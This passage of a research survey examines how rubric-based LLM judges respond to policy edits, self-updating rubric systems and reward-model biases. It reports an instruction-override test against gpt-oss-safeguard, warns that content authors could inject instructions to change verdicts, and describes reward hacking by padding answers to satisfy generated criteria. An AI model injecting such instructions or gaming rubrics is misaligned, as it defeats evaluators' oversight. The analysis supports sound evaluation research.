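Of the 516 verdicts that changed between the strict and the lenient version, 515 went from unsafe to safe, so the judges clearly responded to the policy. But rewording also affected three of the four smaller judges. For those three, moving the exceptions to the front changed 6 to 9 more verdicts per 100 than rerunning did. Rearranging sentences changed about 10 in 100 for Gemini 3 Flash.

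Weng and colleagues conclude that judges respond to changes of meaning and changes of phrasing "with comparable strength" and can't tell them apart. This is an overstatement for the switch from strict to lenient, which changed at least four times as many verdicts as the equivalent rewrites did for every judge. Their conclusion fits small edits better. Softening "must not" to "should avoid" changed about as many verdicts as rewrites that kept the meaning, and with DeepSeek-V3.2 it changed fewer than a rerun did. A developer who makes a modest correction with one of these judges therefore can't easily separate the effect of the new meaning from the effect of rewording the text.

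How much a judge's verdicts will change is also hard to predict. The same switch to a lenient policy changed 32% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 70.5% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Weng and colleagues counted the direction of these changes but didn't report whether the right cases changed, so neither figure is necessarily better. A developer also can't pick one judge as the most stable for every policy, because GPT-5.4-mini was the most stable of the four smaller judges under this policy and the least stable under another.

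GPT-5.6 Sol, the only large model in the test, changed no more verdicts after a rewrite than on a rerun. This suggests that stronger models may be better at ignoring phrasing, though one model can't establish a trend. Weng and colleagues still rate it "fragile". Their overall score is

$$\text{PIS} = \max\big(0,\; 1 - 5\,(0.4\,\Delta + 0.3\,(1 - D) + 0.3\,U)\big)$$

where Δ is the excess after equivalent rewrites (0 if negative), D is the share of strict-to-lenient changes in the right direction, and U is the share of all changes that equivalent rewrites produced on clear-cut cases. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Δ is 0, D is 1 and U is 0.31, so the score is 0.54, and the whole deduction comes from U. But since the rewrites caused no more changes than reruns did, those changes are probably random variation. That is a fault in a judge, but it has little to do with how the judge reads an edited policy.

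### Gaps that the judge fills itself

Some verdicts depend on a rule that isn't in the rubric. Suppose a developer lists accuracy, tone and length without saying how to weigh them. Response A is more accurate than B, B is shorter, and their tone is equally good. The rubric doesn't determine which is better, but the judge will usually name a winner. According to *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), judges without a reasoning step apply a majority rule of their own in such conflicts: they pick the response that wins on more criteria. Two trivial advantages can then outweigh one serious error. A frontier model with a reasoning step still left out the premise about trade-offs that its verdict required.

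If a rubric doesn't say which criterion takes priority, an editor who dislikes the judge's decision has no sentence to change. Comparing the judge with people may not reveal the problem, because they can agree on a case that the rubric doesn't settle. The rubric can state the priority as weights or in a sentence such as "length matters only between equally accurate replies".

A judge can also misread an existing rule. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, describe a HealthBench criterion that a response meets only if it does not ask the user follow-up questions. They gave it to Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna with a made-up response containing only follow-up questions, and both marked the criterion as met. Claude Haiku 4.5 explained correctly that the response should fail, then returned "true", apparently because it confused meeting the criterion with doing what it forbids.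 GPT-6 Luna gave no explanation. This is only one case, and both models ran with little or no reasoning, but it shows how wording a criterion as a prohibition can reverse a verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) investigates a related possibility, that a rubric's wording carries a signal about the score regardless of the response.

Clearer wording should reduce such misreadings, and Han and Kim tested whether it also brings judges' scores closer to people's. They split existing rubrics into 75 small criteria, found the ones five judges disagreed on most, and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them. The judges, which included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, then scored news summaries, medical replies and casual conversations with the old and new rubrics.

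On the summaries, chance-corrected agreement among the judges rose from 0.58 to 0.65. Rewriting the same number of other criteria barely changed it, so the disagreements did point to sentences that the judges had read in different ways. But agreement with human experts didn't measurably change (τ was 0.50 with the original rubric and 0.49 with the edited one). On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement improved by the standard that Han and Kim had set in advance.

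They think this happened because the editing model picked one reading of an ambiguous sentence without knowing which one the experts had in mind. The judges then agreed on a reading that may have been wrong. An edit can therefore make verdicts more consistent without making them more correct. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement among judges to locate unclear criteria and a small set of human labels to decide what those criteria should mean. PReMISE, a method by Roy and colleagues, uses people's choices between responses to make this kind of repair.

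### A rulebook for writing rubrics

Editing thousands of prompt-specific rubrics by hand is impractical. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Alibaba in which people can instead edit the instructions for writing rubrics. These instructions form a "meta-rubric", which states which principles matter, how to weight them and which faults are unacceptable. The meta-rubric has a general level for all tasks and a level for particular domains, such as creative writing.

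Given two responses, the judge first lists their differences. It then uses the meta-rubric to write criteria that fit these differences, assigns a weight to each criterion, and compares the responses on each one, using a scale from −2 to 2. Code computes the weighted average of these scores. People can inspect the criteria and scores behind a verdict, but to change the standard, they edit the meta-rubric.

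An automatic search revises the general level. At the domain level, the system's developers compare the judge's verdicts with human labels, look for recurring errors, and add, delete or modify principles. They avoid rules that fit only one case and check the new version on examples they have set aside. Domain experts periodically audit the proposed changes, settle ambiguous cases and approve revisions before they become part of the meta-rubric. The judge model stays the same throughout.

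To test how much the text matters, Jia and colleagues replaced the refined general level with its first draft and kept the judge and the rest of the prompt the same. Accuracy fell from 90.7% to 85.4% on RewardBench 2 and from 82.3% to 74.6% on a set of Chinese-language preferences, so changing the text alone can evidently improve many verdicts. Removing the domain level, which is the level people edit, had a smaller effect, lowering accuracy on the Chinese set to 80.9%, a difference of about 17 comparisons out of roughly 1,200. Jia and colleagues expect such edits to matter most where tastes vary, as they do across the more than 40 categories in that set.

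These are net figures, so they don't show how many correct verdicts an edit made wrong while correcting others. The design also makes the effect of a single edit hard to predict. An editor can change a sentence about tone in the meta-rubric, but the judge still decides for each pair whether tone becomes a criterion and how much it weighs. Editors therefore have only indirect control over the criteria that determine the verdict, but the text they edit is short enough to read.

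### A judge that reads the policy each time

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models released in October 2025 with downloadable weights, takes a developer's policy directly as input, along with the content to classify. Each model reasons about how the policy applies and returns a verdict. A gaming forum could supply a policy on posts about cheating, and a shop could supply one on fake reviews. If the developer changes the policy, the model uses the new version the next time it runs.

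OpenAI uses an internal model of the same kind, called Safety Reasoner, and reports that it can update policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. It often launches products with a strict policy, then adjusts the policy as it learns more about the risks. But safety reasoning takes a lot of computing power, up to 16% of the total in some launches, so OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to pick out the content that needs a closer look.

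OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tests the models with several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if the verdict is right under every policy:

| Model | Correct under all policies |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% |
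| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, without the extra training | 32.1% |

The measure is strict. If there were five policies and the errors were independent, a model would need to be right about 86% of the time on each to get all five right 46.3% of the time. Training a model to apply policies clearly helped. How well the models follow an edited policy is less clear, because OpenAI didn't publish a test that changes one rule and compares the verdicts before and after.

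The table doesn't include a conventional classifier either. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and may be preferable for complex risks, but it gives no figures. The admission is credible because it comes from the company that released the models. It suggests that developers should choose based on how often their rules change and how many labels they have. A trained classifier is probably better and cheaper for a stable policy with plenty of labels, but there may be no labels to train one on for a new kind of harm.

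OpenAI also warns that the models' reasoning can contain invented content, including rules that aren't in the policy. A person who reads the reasoning to decide which sentence of the policy to change may therefore look for one that doesn't exist.

### Who edits, and what they record

People can edit written criteria without knowing machine learning. The intended users in OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* include engineers, programme managers and people who write policies. This is an advantage if the people editing understand the subject better than the engineers do. For example, a physician can correct a medical criterion without waiting for a new model. But one careless sentence can change thousands of verdicts the same day, whereas a team that retrains a model has to collect labels and test the result first.

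In gpt-oss-safeguard, who can set the rules depends partly on where their text appears in the prompt. OpenAI trained the models to prioritize system messages over developer messages, and developer messages over user messages, so a company that hosts the model can impose rules that its customers can't override. The content being judged should not affect the rules at all, but this protection is imperfect. One test used user messages designed to make the model output a phrase that the developer had forbidden. The larger model resisted in 79% of cases and the smaller one in 44%, and both did worse than the versions without the extra training. The test used a chat setting, so the figures for classification may differ. Still, an author who can insert instructions into the content being judged may be able to change the verdict without editing the policy.

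Jia and colleagues describe an approval step in which one person proposes a change and an expert reviews it before it takes effect. This is a reasonable minimum, but the expert needs to see verdicts as well as the new wording. Suppose the expert keeps 500 labelled replies. Rerunning the old rubric changes 20 verdicts, and running the new one changes 50, so only about 30 changes, or 6% of the replies, are due to the edit. The expert can read all 50 to check whether the changes are the intended ones, which a single accuracy figure wouldn't show.

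A record of the edit should include what changed, when, why and on whose authority. Han and Kim set a good example in the log of changes to their experimental plan. They give a date and a reason for each change, including one that relaxed a rule after a judge had failed it, and they note that one incident happened while the evaluation was already running. Such a log should be kept out of the text that the judge reads. When Weng and colleagues added version numbers and notes about a review committee to their safety policy, between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly from safe to unsafe. The judges may have taken the notes as a sign that the policy was stricter.

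If the judge's scores were used to train another model, the record should also include the version of the rubric behind those scores, because editing the rubric doesn't change a model that has already learned from the old one. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) shows that developers can revise priorities in a rubric-based reward and then change a model's behaviour to match by training it further. The paper tested this on only some of the rubric's dimensions, and editors can't directly control any behaviour that the rubric omits.

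Finally, the record should include the exact judge model and its settings, because the same rubric can produce different scores with a new judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends having the new judge score a fixed set of familiar responses before it scores anything important. If all the scores have moved up or down together, the developer can correct for the shift. If the responses now rank in a different order, no general correction will restore the old one, and the developer has to score the old responses again. If the new judge can no longer tell good responses from bad ones, the developer shouldn't use it.

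## Criteria that update automatically

Before people can edit a rubric, they have to notice a problem with it. Suppose a shop switches its chatbot to a new language model, and the chatbot starts telling customers that it uses the products itself ("I've had this kettle for years"). The shop's rubric covers only correct product details, tone and length, so the judge gives these replies full marks until someone reads enough of them to spot the pattern. Lin and colleagues call a judge evolvable if its rules update automatically when a new kind of failure appears.

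An automatic update has five parts: a trigger, someone or something that proposes the change, a test for accepting it, a policy on how much of the old version to keep, and a rule for when a human must approve. For the kettle replies, the trigger could be that the judge's scores no longer match ratings by the shop's staff. A language model could then propose the criterion "the reply doesn't claim personal experience". The system could accept it if the new rubric matches the staff's ratings better than the old one on replies that weren't used in the update, and keep the old rubric on file. A manager might have to approve new criteria but not small changes of wording.

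Papers use the word "evolution" for systems that differ in most of these parts. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) presents RubricForge, which searches for a good rubric once and then freezes it. Lin and colleagues designed GrowLoop to revise its rubric repeatedly as models fail in new ways. In three other systems, the criteria change while a model trains against them: EvoLM (*EVOLM*, Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026); EvoRubrics (*EvoRubrics*, Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026); and RACE (*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

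| Part | RubricForge | GrowLoop | EvoLM, EvoRubrics and RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A developer starts the search | The judge disagrees with experts, or a failure fits no criterion | EvoLM: a fixed schedule. EvoRubrics: every training step. RACE: scores stop separating responses |
| Proposer | A language model that reflects on the judge's verdicts | Language models that diagnose the disagreements | A model that learns to write rubrics |
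| Test | Agreement with known outcomes | The edit must also fix other errors of the same type | No pass or fail; training favours rubrics that separate responses |
| What remains | The winning rubric, unchanged | The current text, minus whatever the edit displaces | The rubric writer's adjusted weights |
| Human role | People can read the frozen text | Experts label new cases when the rubric needs a new dimension | None during training |

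### One search, then a frozen rubric

RubricForge judges records of what an AI agent did, for example when it tried to change a customer's booking. A program can check the final state of the database in a simulation, but in a live system such a check might require issuing a real refund, so the judge has to decide from the record alone whether the agent succeeded.

The search uses records with known outcomes. A language model analyzes the judge's verdicts and rewrites the rubric, and the system selects the version with which the judge's verdicts best match the outcomes on a separate validation set. The judge, a 7-billion-parameter model, doesn't change. On τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the search raised agreement on the validation set from 65.4% to 76.9%.

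Quinn and colleagues care most about the false-pass rate, the share of failed attempts that the judge passes, because a false pass can put a broken agent in front of customers, while a false fail only requires another attempt. On new τ-bench tasks, the false-pass rate was 11.5% with the RubricForge rubric and 17.3% with a generic hand-written one. This is a reduction of a third, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as roughly half as many false passes. The percentages are consistent with 6 and 9 false passes out of 52 failed attempts.

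The whole difference between the two rubrics on τ-bench came from three attempts, all of which favoured RubricForge. If the rubrics were equally good, three disagreements would all favour the same one a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³). Quinn and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in overall agreement isn't statistically significant. The lower false-pass rate comes from the same three attempts, so it isn't well established either.

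Freezing the rubric makes scores easy to compare over time. But if agents start to fail in a new way, the rubric stays the same until someone collects new outcomes and repeats the search. So although RubricForge writes criteria automatically, it doesn't meet the definition of evolvable.

### GrowLoop's revision loop

GrowLoop first has a language model study rubrics from existing benchmarks and the 50 conversations that experts have rated. The model turns faults that always earned the lowest rating into a safety rubric and merges the other candidate criteria into a quality rubric. Lin and colleagues keep the two apart because they want the safety rubric to catch every fatal fault, whereas the quality rubric has to make finer distinctions. Each rubric then goes through the same loop:

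1. The judge scores the seed responses (the expert-rated ones) with the current rubric and writes out its reasoning.
2. The system compares the scores with the experts' ratings and lists the disagreements.
3. Language models diagnose which part of the rubric caused each recurring type of disagreement.
4. They revise the rubric. They try to fix the definition of a dimension before its score levels, and the score levels before adding special rules. Every addition requires a deletion, and the whole text must stay under a character limit.
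5. In a leave-one-out check, the system sets aside the case that prompted an edit. It keeps the edit only if it still resolves other disagreements of the same type.
6. The loop repeats until the judge agrees with the experts on 90% of responses for safety or 85% for quality.

For the quality rubric, one language model proposes each revision, another looks for reasons why it won't generalise, and a third reconciles the proposal with the objections. The safety rubric doesn't need this process because its rules are independent, so the system can easily trace an error to one of them.

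The safety rubric reached 91.5% agreement after 6 rounds. On the 133 seed responses without fatal faults, the quality rubric's agreement rose from 65.4% to 86.6% in 10 rounds, a gain of about 28 responses. Both figures come from the same 50 conversations that the system used to revise the rubrics, so they only show how well the rubrics fit those conversations. Lin and colleagues also give different final figures elsewhere, 95.3% for safety and 85.7% for quality, without explaining the difference.

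One revision shows how the loop works. In a seed conversation, a user pushes the chatbot away over five turns and finally says they don't want to listen. The chatbot replies that it will stop talking and keep them company quietly. The experts rated this reply poor, but the judge rated it good. The rubric gave 4 out of 5 for length if the content stayed on topic without obvious repetition, and the offer of company was on topic.

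The diagnosis was that the rule did not distinguish relevant content from requested content. The new version gives a 4 only if the user explicitly asked for all the content and the length suits the question. The reply's length score fell from 4 to 3, which lowered its overall score from 4.0 to 3.7. This is below the 3.9 threshold for a good rating, so the judge's rating now matched the experts'.

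Lin and colleagues then tried the new rule on a conversation they wrote with different wording but the same pattern of rejection. In it, the chatbot says it will still be there if the user wants to talk one day. This reply was good under the old rule but poor under the new one, which matched the human rating, while a plain "OK" still counted as good. The new rule therefore doesn't depend on the wording of the original conversation. But one conversation written to resemble the first isn't enough to show how often the rule is right in others, such as when a lonely user would welcome the offer.

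### New kinds of failure

The loop can fix a rule only if the rated conversations reveal the problem. For later failures, GrowLoop has a table of triggers that determines what the system changes and whether it needs people:

| What the system notices | What it does | New expert labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Judges apply an existing dimension less consistently | Rewrites the descriptions of its score levels | No |
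| A recurring failure fits no existing dimension | Adds a dimension | Yes |
| A failure overlaps with existing dimensions, but none covers it | Adds a dimension and narrows the ones it overlaps with | Yes |
| A test conversation no longer separates strong models from weak ones | Replaces the conversation | No |
| The strongest model gets close to full marks | Makes the conversations harder | No |

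The chatbot's claims about its kettle would not fit any dimension in the shop's rubric. GrowLoop is only partly evolvable because it can detect this failure and draft a new dimension by itself, but its rules require experts to rate some of the replies and confirm that they are bad before it can add the dimension.

It makes sense to involve people here, because a change in the chatbot's behaviour may be an improvement, and criteria that don't cover the change can't be used to judge it. But the experts' standards may have drifted since they rated the first 50 conversations, so their new labels may not be consistent with the old ones.

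Lin and colleagues tested one full cycle of GrowLoop, in which they developed the rubrics, used them to generate 500 test conversations, and identified dimensions that the next revision should address. They didn't report a second cycle, in which experts would rate some of the new conversations and the system would revise its rubric to match. They say that this work continues in their product and that they next want to show at least three cycles, including how many human labels each new dimension requires. Until then, their claim that GrowLoop is evolvable rests mainly on its design.

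### Criteria that change during training

A rubric can become less useful as the model being trained improves. If every response meets every criterion, all the scores are the same and the model has nothing to learn from them. EvoLM, EvoRubrics and RACE try to prevent this by also training a rubric generator, a model that writes a new rubric for each question.

In EvoLM, the same 8-billion-parameter model answers questions and writes rubrics, depending on its prompt. A much smaller judge model, which doesn't change, scores the answers. Training alternates between 50 steps of improving the answers and 50 steps of improving the rubrics.

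To improve the rubrics, Li and colleagues need pairs of responses in which one is better. They get them mainly by pairing a current response, a⁺, with one that the model wrote 20 to 100 steps earlier, a⁻. They assume that the later response is better because the model has had more training. A good rubric r should then lead the judge J to give the later response a higher score. In theory, the judge's scores take the place of the reward model's scores in the Bradley–Terry formula. In practice, Li and colleagues reward the generator for the gap between the two scores and for writing the rubric in a valid format:

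$$\text{reward}(r) = 0.7\,\big(J(r, a^+) - J(r, a^-)\big) + 0.3\,F(r)$$

F is 1 if the format is valid and 0 otherwise. Suppose a vague rubric with a valid format leads the judge to score the two responses 0.7 and 0.6. It earns 0.07 + 0.3 = 0.37. A more specific rubric that produces scores of 0.9 and 0.4 earns 0.65, so training makes rubrics like it more likely. A penalty also discourages the generator from moving too far from its original behaviour.

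The generator learned to write longer and more specific criteria. For a question about the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the untrained generator wrote five equally weighted criteria, such as "correctly calculates the maximum area". After 1,000 training steps, it put 80% of the weight on a criterion that contained the answer, 144. A small judge can check for a number more easily than it can check a proof. But the generator has no answer key, so if it gets the answer wrong, the rubric will reward wrong answers.

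Li and colleagues define bare labels as criteria of at most 40 characters, such as "Flow and Coherence". Across 100 questions, bare labels made up 21.9% of the untrained model's criteria and 0.3% of the trained generator's. The share of criteria that contain specific expected values rose from 6.9% to 19.3%.

Chen and colleagues trained the same base model on an EvoLM-style fixed schedule before they built RACE, and their results were less tidy. The first column of figures below comes from EvoLM and the others from their run:

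| Training step | Bare labels, EvoLM | Bare labels, later run | Valid format, later run | Response groups with identical scores, later run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 12.3% | 9% | 70% | 32% |
| 400 | 8.5% | 4% | 87% | 27% |
| 600 | 1.7% | 5% | 99% | 27% |
| 800 | 1.4% | 10% | 95% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 12% | 82% | 44% |

In the later run, bare labels became more common again after step 400, and by the end 44% of the groups had identical scores. The training data or settings may explain the difference, but the steady improvement in EvoLM may not be typical of the method.

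Groups with identical scores are a problem because these systems learn from differences within a group of responses to the same question. With r for a response's score, μ for the group's average and σ for its standard deviation, the training signal is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If all eight responses score 0.9, every A is 0 and the model learns nothing from that question.

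RACE looks for the cause of such ties. If the responses in a group are nearly identical in wording and meaning, the system leaves them out of training. If they differ but their scores hardly do, it blames the rubric and stores the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. It starts improving the rubrics when too many groups have uniformly high scores, and returns to training on answers when the rubrics stop improving. A new rubric earns a reward based on the gap m between its scores for a stored pair, compared with the gap under the old rubric:

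$$\text{reward} = \operatorname{clip}_{[-1,1]}\left(\frac{m_{\text{new}}}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\, 0.05)}\right)$$

Suppose the old rubric gave the two responses 0.90 and 0.88. A new rubric that gives them 0.80 and 0.77 earns 0.03 / 0.05 = 0.6. One that gives them 0.77 and 0.80 earns −0.6, because it reverses the old order. Rewarding agreement with the old order keeps the new criteria consistent with the old ones but also preserves the old rubric's mistakes. If the old scores were exactly equal, a fixed tie-breaking rule decides which response counts as better, so the generator may learn to produce criteria that support an arbitrary choice.

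EvoRubrics updates the generator at every training step. The model writes several answers and several rubrics for each question, and a judge scores every answer with every rubric. One part of the generator's reward is the standard deviation of a rubric's scores S across the M answers:

$$r_{\text{disc}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(S_i - \bar{S}\big)^2}$$

Unlike the gap in EvoLM, this measure does not depend on which answers are better. A rubric that gives two good answers 0.9 and two bad ones 0.1 earns 0.4, and swapping the scores would earn the same. Ding and colleagues therefore add three equally weighted rewards for the generator: one for criteria that differ in meaning, one for similarity to a reference rubric, and one for rubrics that help the model revise its answers to score higher on the reference rubric. They train on HealthBench, where the references come from physicians.

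It is unclear how much the changing criteria help the trained model. In EvoLM, the trained model averaged 69.3% on twelve benchmarks. It averaged 67.5% when the rubrics came from an untrained generator, and at most 68.3% when Li and colleagues trained the generator first and then froze it. But in a variant with a simpler reward for the generator, the model averaged 69.5% even though only 23% of the rubrics had a valid format by the end of training. The quality of the rubrics may therefore explain little of the improvement.

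### Scores from different versions

When the rubric changes, a new score may reflect the new rubric instead of the model. Suppose the shop's chatbot scores 78 in March with the old rubric and 71 in June with the new one. It seems to have got worse. To find out, the developer scores both months' replies with both rubrics:

| | Old rubric | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| March replies | 78 | 69 |
| June replies | 80 | 71 |

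The chatbot improved by 2 points under either rubric, and the new rubric is 9 points stricter. The usual way to separate these two effects is to score a fixed set of responses, called anchor cases, with every new version of the rubric. Having a new judge model score familiar responses is the same precaution.

Anchor cases measure only the changes that affect them. If none of the anchors contains a false claim about owning a kettle, a new criterion against such claims won't change their scores, even if it fails many other replies. So the developer has to keep the old anchors and add new ones for each new kind of failure. Lin and colleagues leave frozen anchors, along with rules for returning to an earlier rubric, to future work.

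GrowLoop also changes its test conversations, which makes scores even harder to compare over time. It accepts a set of conversations only if the strongest model averages between 60 and 75 points out of 100. In the published set, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 69.5. If a much better model appears, the system makes the conversations harder until that model's average falls within the same range. This keeps the test useful for ranking current models, but a score of 70 wouldn't mean the same level of quality from one year to another. To measure progress, the developer would also have to keep running the old conversations with the old rubric.

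Training depends less on scores being comparable over time. EvoLM uses one rubric for all the responses to a question and compares them only with each other, so it doesn't matter whether last week's rubric was stricter. But a rise in average reward during training is then weak evidence that the model has improved, because it could come from easier rubrics instead of better answers. Developers therefore need an outside test that stays the same.

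When the test conversations change too, the version record has to identify the test set as well as the rubric and the judge model. If a generator writes a new rubric for every question, the developer should save each rubric's text, because the same generator may write a different one next time.

### Rules that fit too few cases

GrowLoop's quality rubric has 18 dimensions, each with a weight and five score levels, and the loop also sets the threshold between poor and good. With only 133 responses to match, such a rubric could easily overfit. The character limit helps because it leaves little room for rules about single cases. The leave-one-out check also rejects edits that fix only the case that prompted them.

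But the check still uses other seed conversations, which helped shape the rest of the rubric. It can show that a problem recurs in the seeds, though not that it occurs outside them. To test that, the developer has to hold back some conversations from the system during revision. Quinn and colleagues did this by putting different tasks in their search and test sets.

Lin and colleagues also tested their finished rubric on 178 further conversations. It matched the experts' judgment (a preference or a tie) in 78% of 355 comparisons between responses, so it generalizes to some extent. However, GrowLoop had generated those conversations with the help of the same rubric, so they probably contain more of the situations that the rubric covers than real conversations would.

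Repeated updates make the problem worse. If a developer tests twenty successive versions of the rubric on the same held-out conversations and keeps whichever does best, the rubric gradually becomes tailored to those conversations too. A system that updates indefinitely therefore needs a regular supply of new human labels, even when the trigger table doesn't require them.

### Criteria that separate but don't matter

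A criterion can separate responses well without describing anything that people want. In EvoLM, the later response counts as the better one. If the trained model has begun to pad its answers, "covers at least five points" separates later responses from earlier ones. The generator then earns a reward for writing that criterion, and the trained model scores higher by padding more. This would be a form of reward hacking that the rubric reinforces.

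Two of the published examples suggest how valued criteria can lose weight or disappear. One prompt asks for a 500-word article in three sections. At step 100, the rubric gave 10% of its weight to the word count. By step 1,000, its three criteria covered the sections, anecdotes and quotations, but not length. In another prompt, a user describes a constant sense of dread. The criterion about empathetic language had a weight of 0.30 at step 100, but tone had only 0.10 at step 1,000. The small judge may not be able to count words or assess tone reliably, in which case such criteria would do little to widen the gap between scores.

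These are only two examples, and there is some evidence in the other direction. Li and colleagues compared how generated rubrics and expert rubrics ranked the same answers. On HealthBench, the EvoLM generator's rubrics agreed with the experts' on 58.4% of pairs of answers, compared with 53.0% for the untrained model's. On a set of research questions, the figures were 59.3% and 57.2%. Training on separation moved the criteria slightly closer to the experts', but guessing would achieve about 50%, so the trained generator is still a poor substitute for an expert.

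EvoRubrics provides a more direct test, because Ding and colleagues also trained a version without reference rubrics. These are the results for a 4-billion-parameter model:

| Training | HealthBench Hard | Other medical questions | MT-Bench, first turn (out of 10) | FollowBench, all instructions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 56.0% | 7.82 | 47.8% |
| Fixed reference rubrics | 27.8% | 42.2% | 6.04 | 32.5% |
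| EvoRubrics with references | 36.6% | 60.5% | 7.74 | 53.9% |
| EvoRubrics without references | 34.0% | 41.7% | 6.55 | 34.5% |

Without references, the trained model improved on the benchmark closest to its training data but fell well below the original model on the other three. Some of that decline came from an earlier stage of training on another model's answers, but the scores fell further after that stage. Ding and colleagues observe that the generator drifted towards safety, which is prominent in the medical data, and warn that such systems may settle on narrow criteria.

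The comparison supports keeping a human reference in the generator's reward, but not leaving the rubrics unchanged, since the model trained on the fixed reference rubrics also did worse on the same three benchmarks. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

A reference rubric can't help with failures that nobody foresaw when writing it. For those, the developer can periodically show people the pairs of responses whose scores differ most on each of the newest criteria, and ask which response they prefer. If people have no preference, or prefer the response with the lower score, the developer should remove that criterion.

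### Machine edits that undo human ones

Automatic updating can also conflict with editability. Suppose a physician adds a sentence to a GrowLoop rubric saying that a reply must not discourage users from having abnormal test results checked. Some weeks later, the system has to delete something to make room for a rule about greetings. None of the seed conversations involves test results, so the loop could delete the physician's sentence without changing agreement on those conversations.

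Lin and colleagues don't report testing what happens to human edits in later rounds. A developer could help protect these edits by locking sentences that people have written, or by requiring approval before the system deletes one. The version record can show which sentences those are. But locked sentences count toward the character limit, and some will eventually be out of date. It may be better to store a few labelled replies with each human edit and reject any revision that makes the judge mislabel them. The system can then reword the physician's sentence or merge it with another, as long as the judge still fails the replies that sentence was meant to catch.

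Human edits are even less durable when a model learns to write the rubrics. In EvoLM, a person can correct the rubric for one question, but the correction doesn't change the generator's weights, which produce the next rubric. The person could change the instructions in the generator's prompt, though training may have made the generator less responsive to them. In EvoRubrics, people can edit the reference rubrics, but their edits affect new rubrics only after further training. Anyone can read the criteria these generators write, but the standard used to produce them is again stored in the weights.

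## How rubric judges compare with end-to-end learned reward models

An end-to-end learned reward model stores its whole standard in its weights. Lin and colleagues think developers should judge subjective qualities, such as whether a reply sounds natural, by written rules rather than with such a model. They reason that because a learned reward model has no explicit rules, developers can't fix a systematic bias at its source and have to retrain the model, which may replace known biases with unknown ones.

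Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, make a similar case for their rubric-based reward model. They add that a score without reasons leaves more room for reward hacking, and that a robust reward model needs many expert labels.

Even if rubric judges are easier to repair than learned reward models, they may match people's judgements less well. The case for rubrics therefore also needs evidence about accuracy.

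### Whether the rules are explicit

Unlike most learned reward models, a rubric judge has explicit rules, but the model that applies them also relies on standards encoded in its weights.

Explicit rules also help only the people who can read them. Lin and colleagues published five of the 18 dimensions in their quality rubric and three of the six standards in their safety rubric, and withheld the rest as company property. Their own staff can inspect and correct every rule, but outsiders can't check the unpublished ones any more easily than they could read a reward model's weights.

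### Whether a bias can be repaired

Reward models certainly have systematic biases. RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, varies the style of the responses it compares. In its easy comparisons the better response is also the more elaborate one, and in its hard comparisons the worse response is longer or more heavily formatted. Yang and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Evaluator | Output | Easy | Hard |
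|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Score only | 91.8% | 44.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Score only | 89.0% | 46.6% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Score only | 82.2% | 49.8% |
| RM-R1, 32B | Reasoning, then verdict | 86.3% | 70.4% |
| BR-RM-Qwen-8B | Reasoning, then verdict | 91.7% | 76.1% |
| CDRRM, 8B, untrained judge | Rubric, then verdict | 90.4% | 81.1% |

On the hard comparisons, the three models that output only a score did slightly worse than guessing. All three date from 2024, and the table doesn't include newer ones such as Skywork-Reward-V2. The rubric judge did best, but BR-RM, which Yang and colleagues don't class as rubric-based, came within five points of it. Much of the improvement may therefore come from analysing the responses before choosing, whether or not the analysis uses criteria.

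Developers can often correct a reward model's scores for a preference for length, though they can't delete the preference itself. If the model gives a 300-word answer 2.0 and a 60-word answer 1.4, subtracting 0.005 per word changes the scores to 0.5 and 1.1, and the short answer wins. ArmoRM's developers did something similar, adjusting its other scores until they no longer correlated with its verbosity score. ArmoRM still got only half of the hard comparisons right, perhaps because style involves more than length. Such corrections also work only when a program can measure the bias, and no simple formula would remove a preference for replies that give a US hotline number.

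Lin and colleagues are right that nobody can repair a reward model's bias at its source, but developers can still reduce it. Rubric judges have a version of the same problem. A developer can rewrite a rule that causes bias, but some biases come from the judge model itself, as when a judge favours whichever response has the more recent date on it. The developer can add an instruction to ignore dates, but that also corrects the bias from outside and may have side effects. In the experiment by Brown and colleagues, an instruction not to defer to earlier reviews also stopped judges from accepting valid corrections.

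### Whether an edit is safer than retraining

Retraining changes many weights at once, so it could easily introduce a bias that nobody looks for. Lin and colleagues haven't tested whether it does, and rubric edits carry the same risk.

Their best example is the rule that a reply should contain only what the user asked for. Adding it corrected the judge's score for one reply, so the judge agreed with the experts on all four replies in that conversation instead of three. But under the finished rubric, three or more unrequested sentences lower a reply's length score to 2, which prevents it from being rated good regardless of its other scores. Length also has the highest weight of the published dimensions, at 0.17. The edit may therefore have replaced a bias towards padding with a bias towards replies that are too short. For example, a reply could be marked down for adding three sentences of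 warning about a gas leak.

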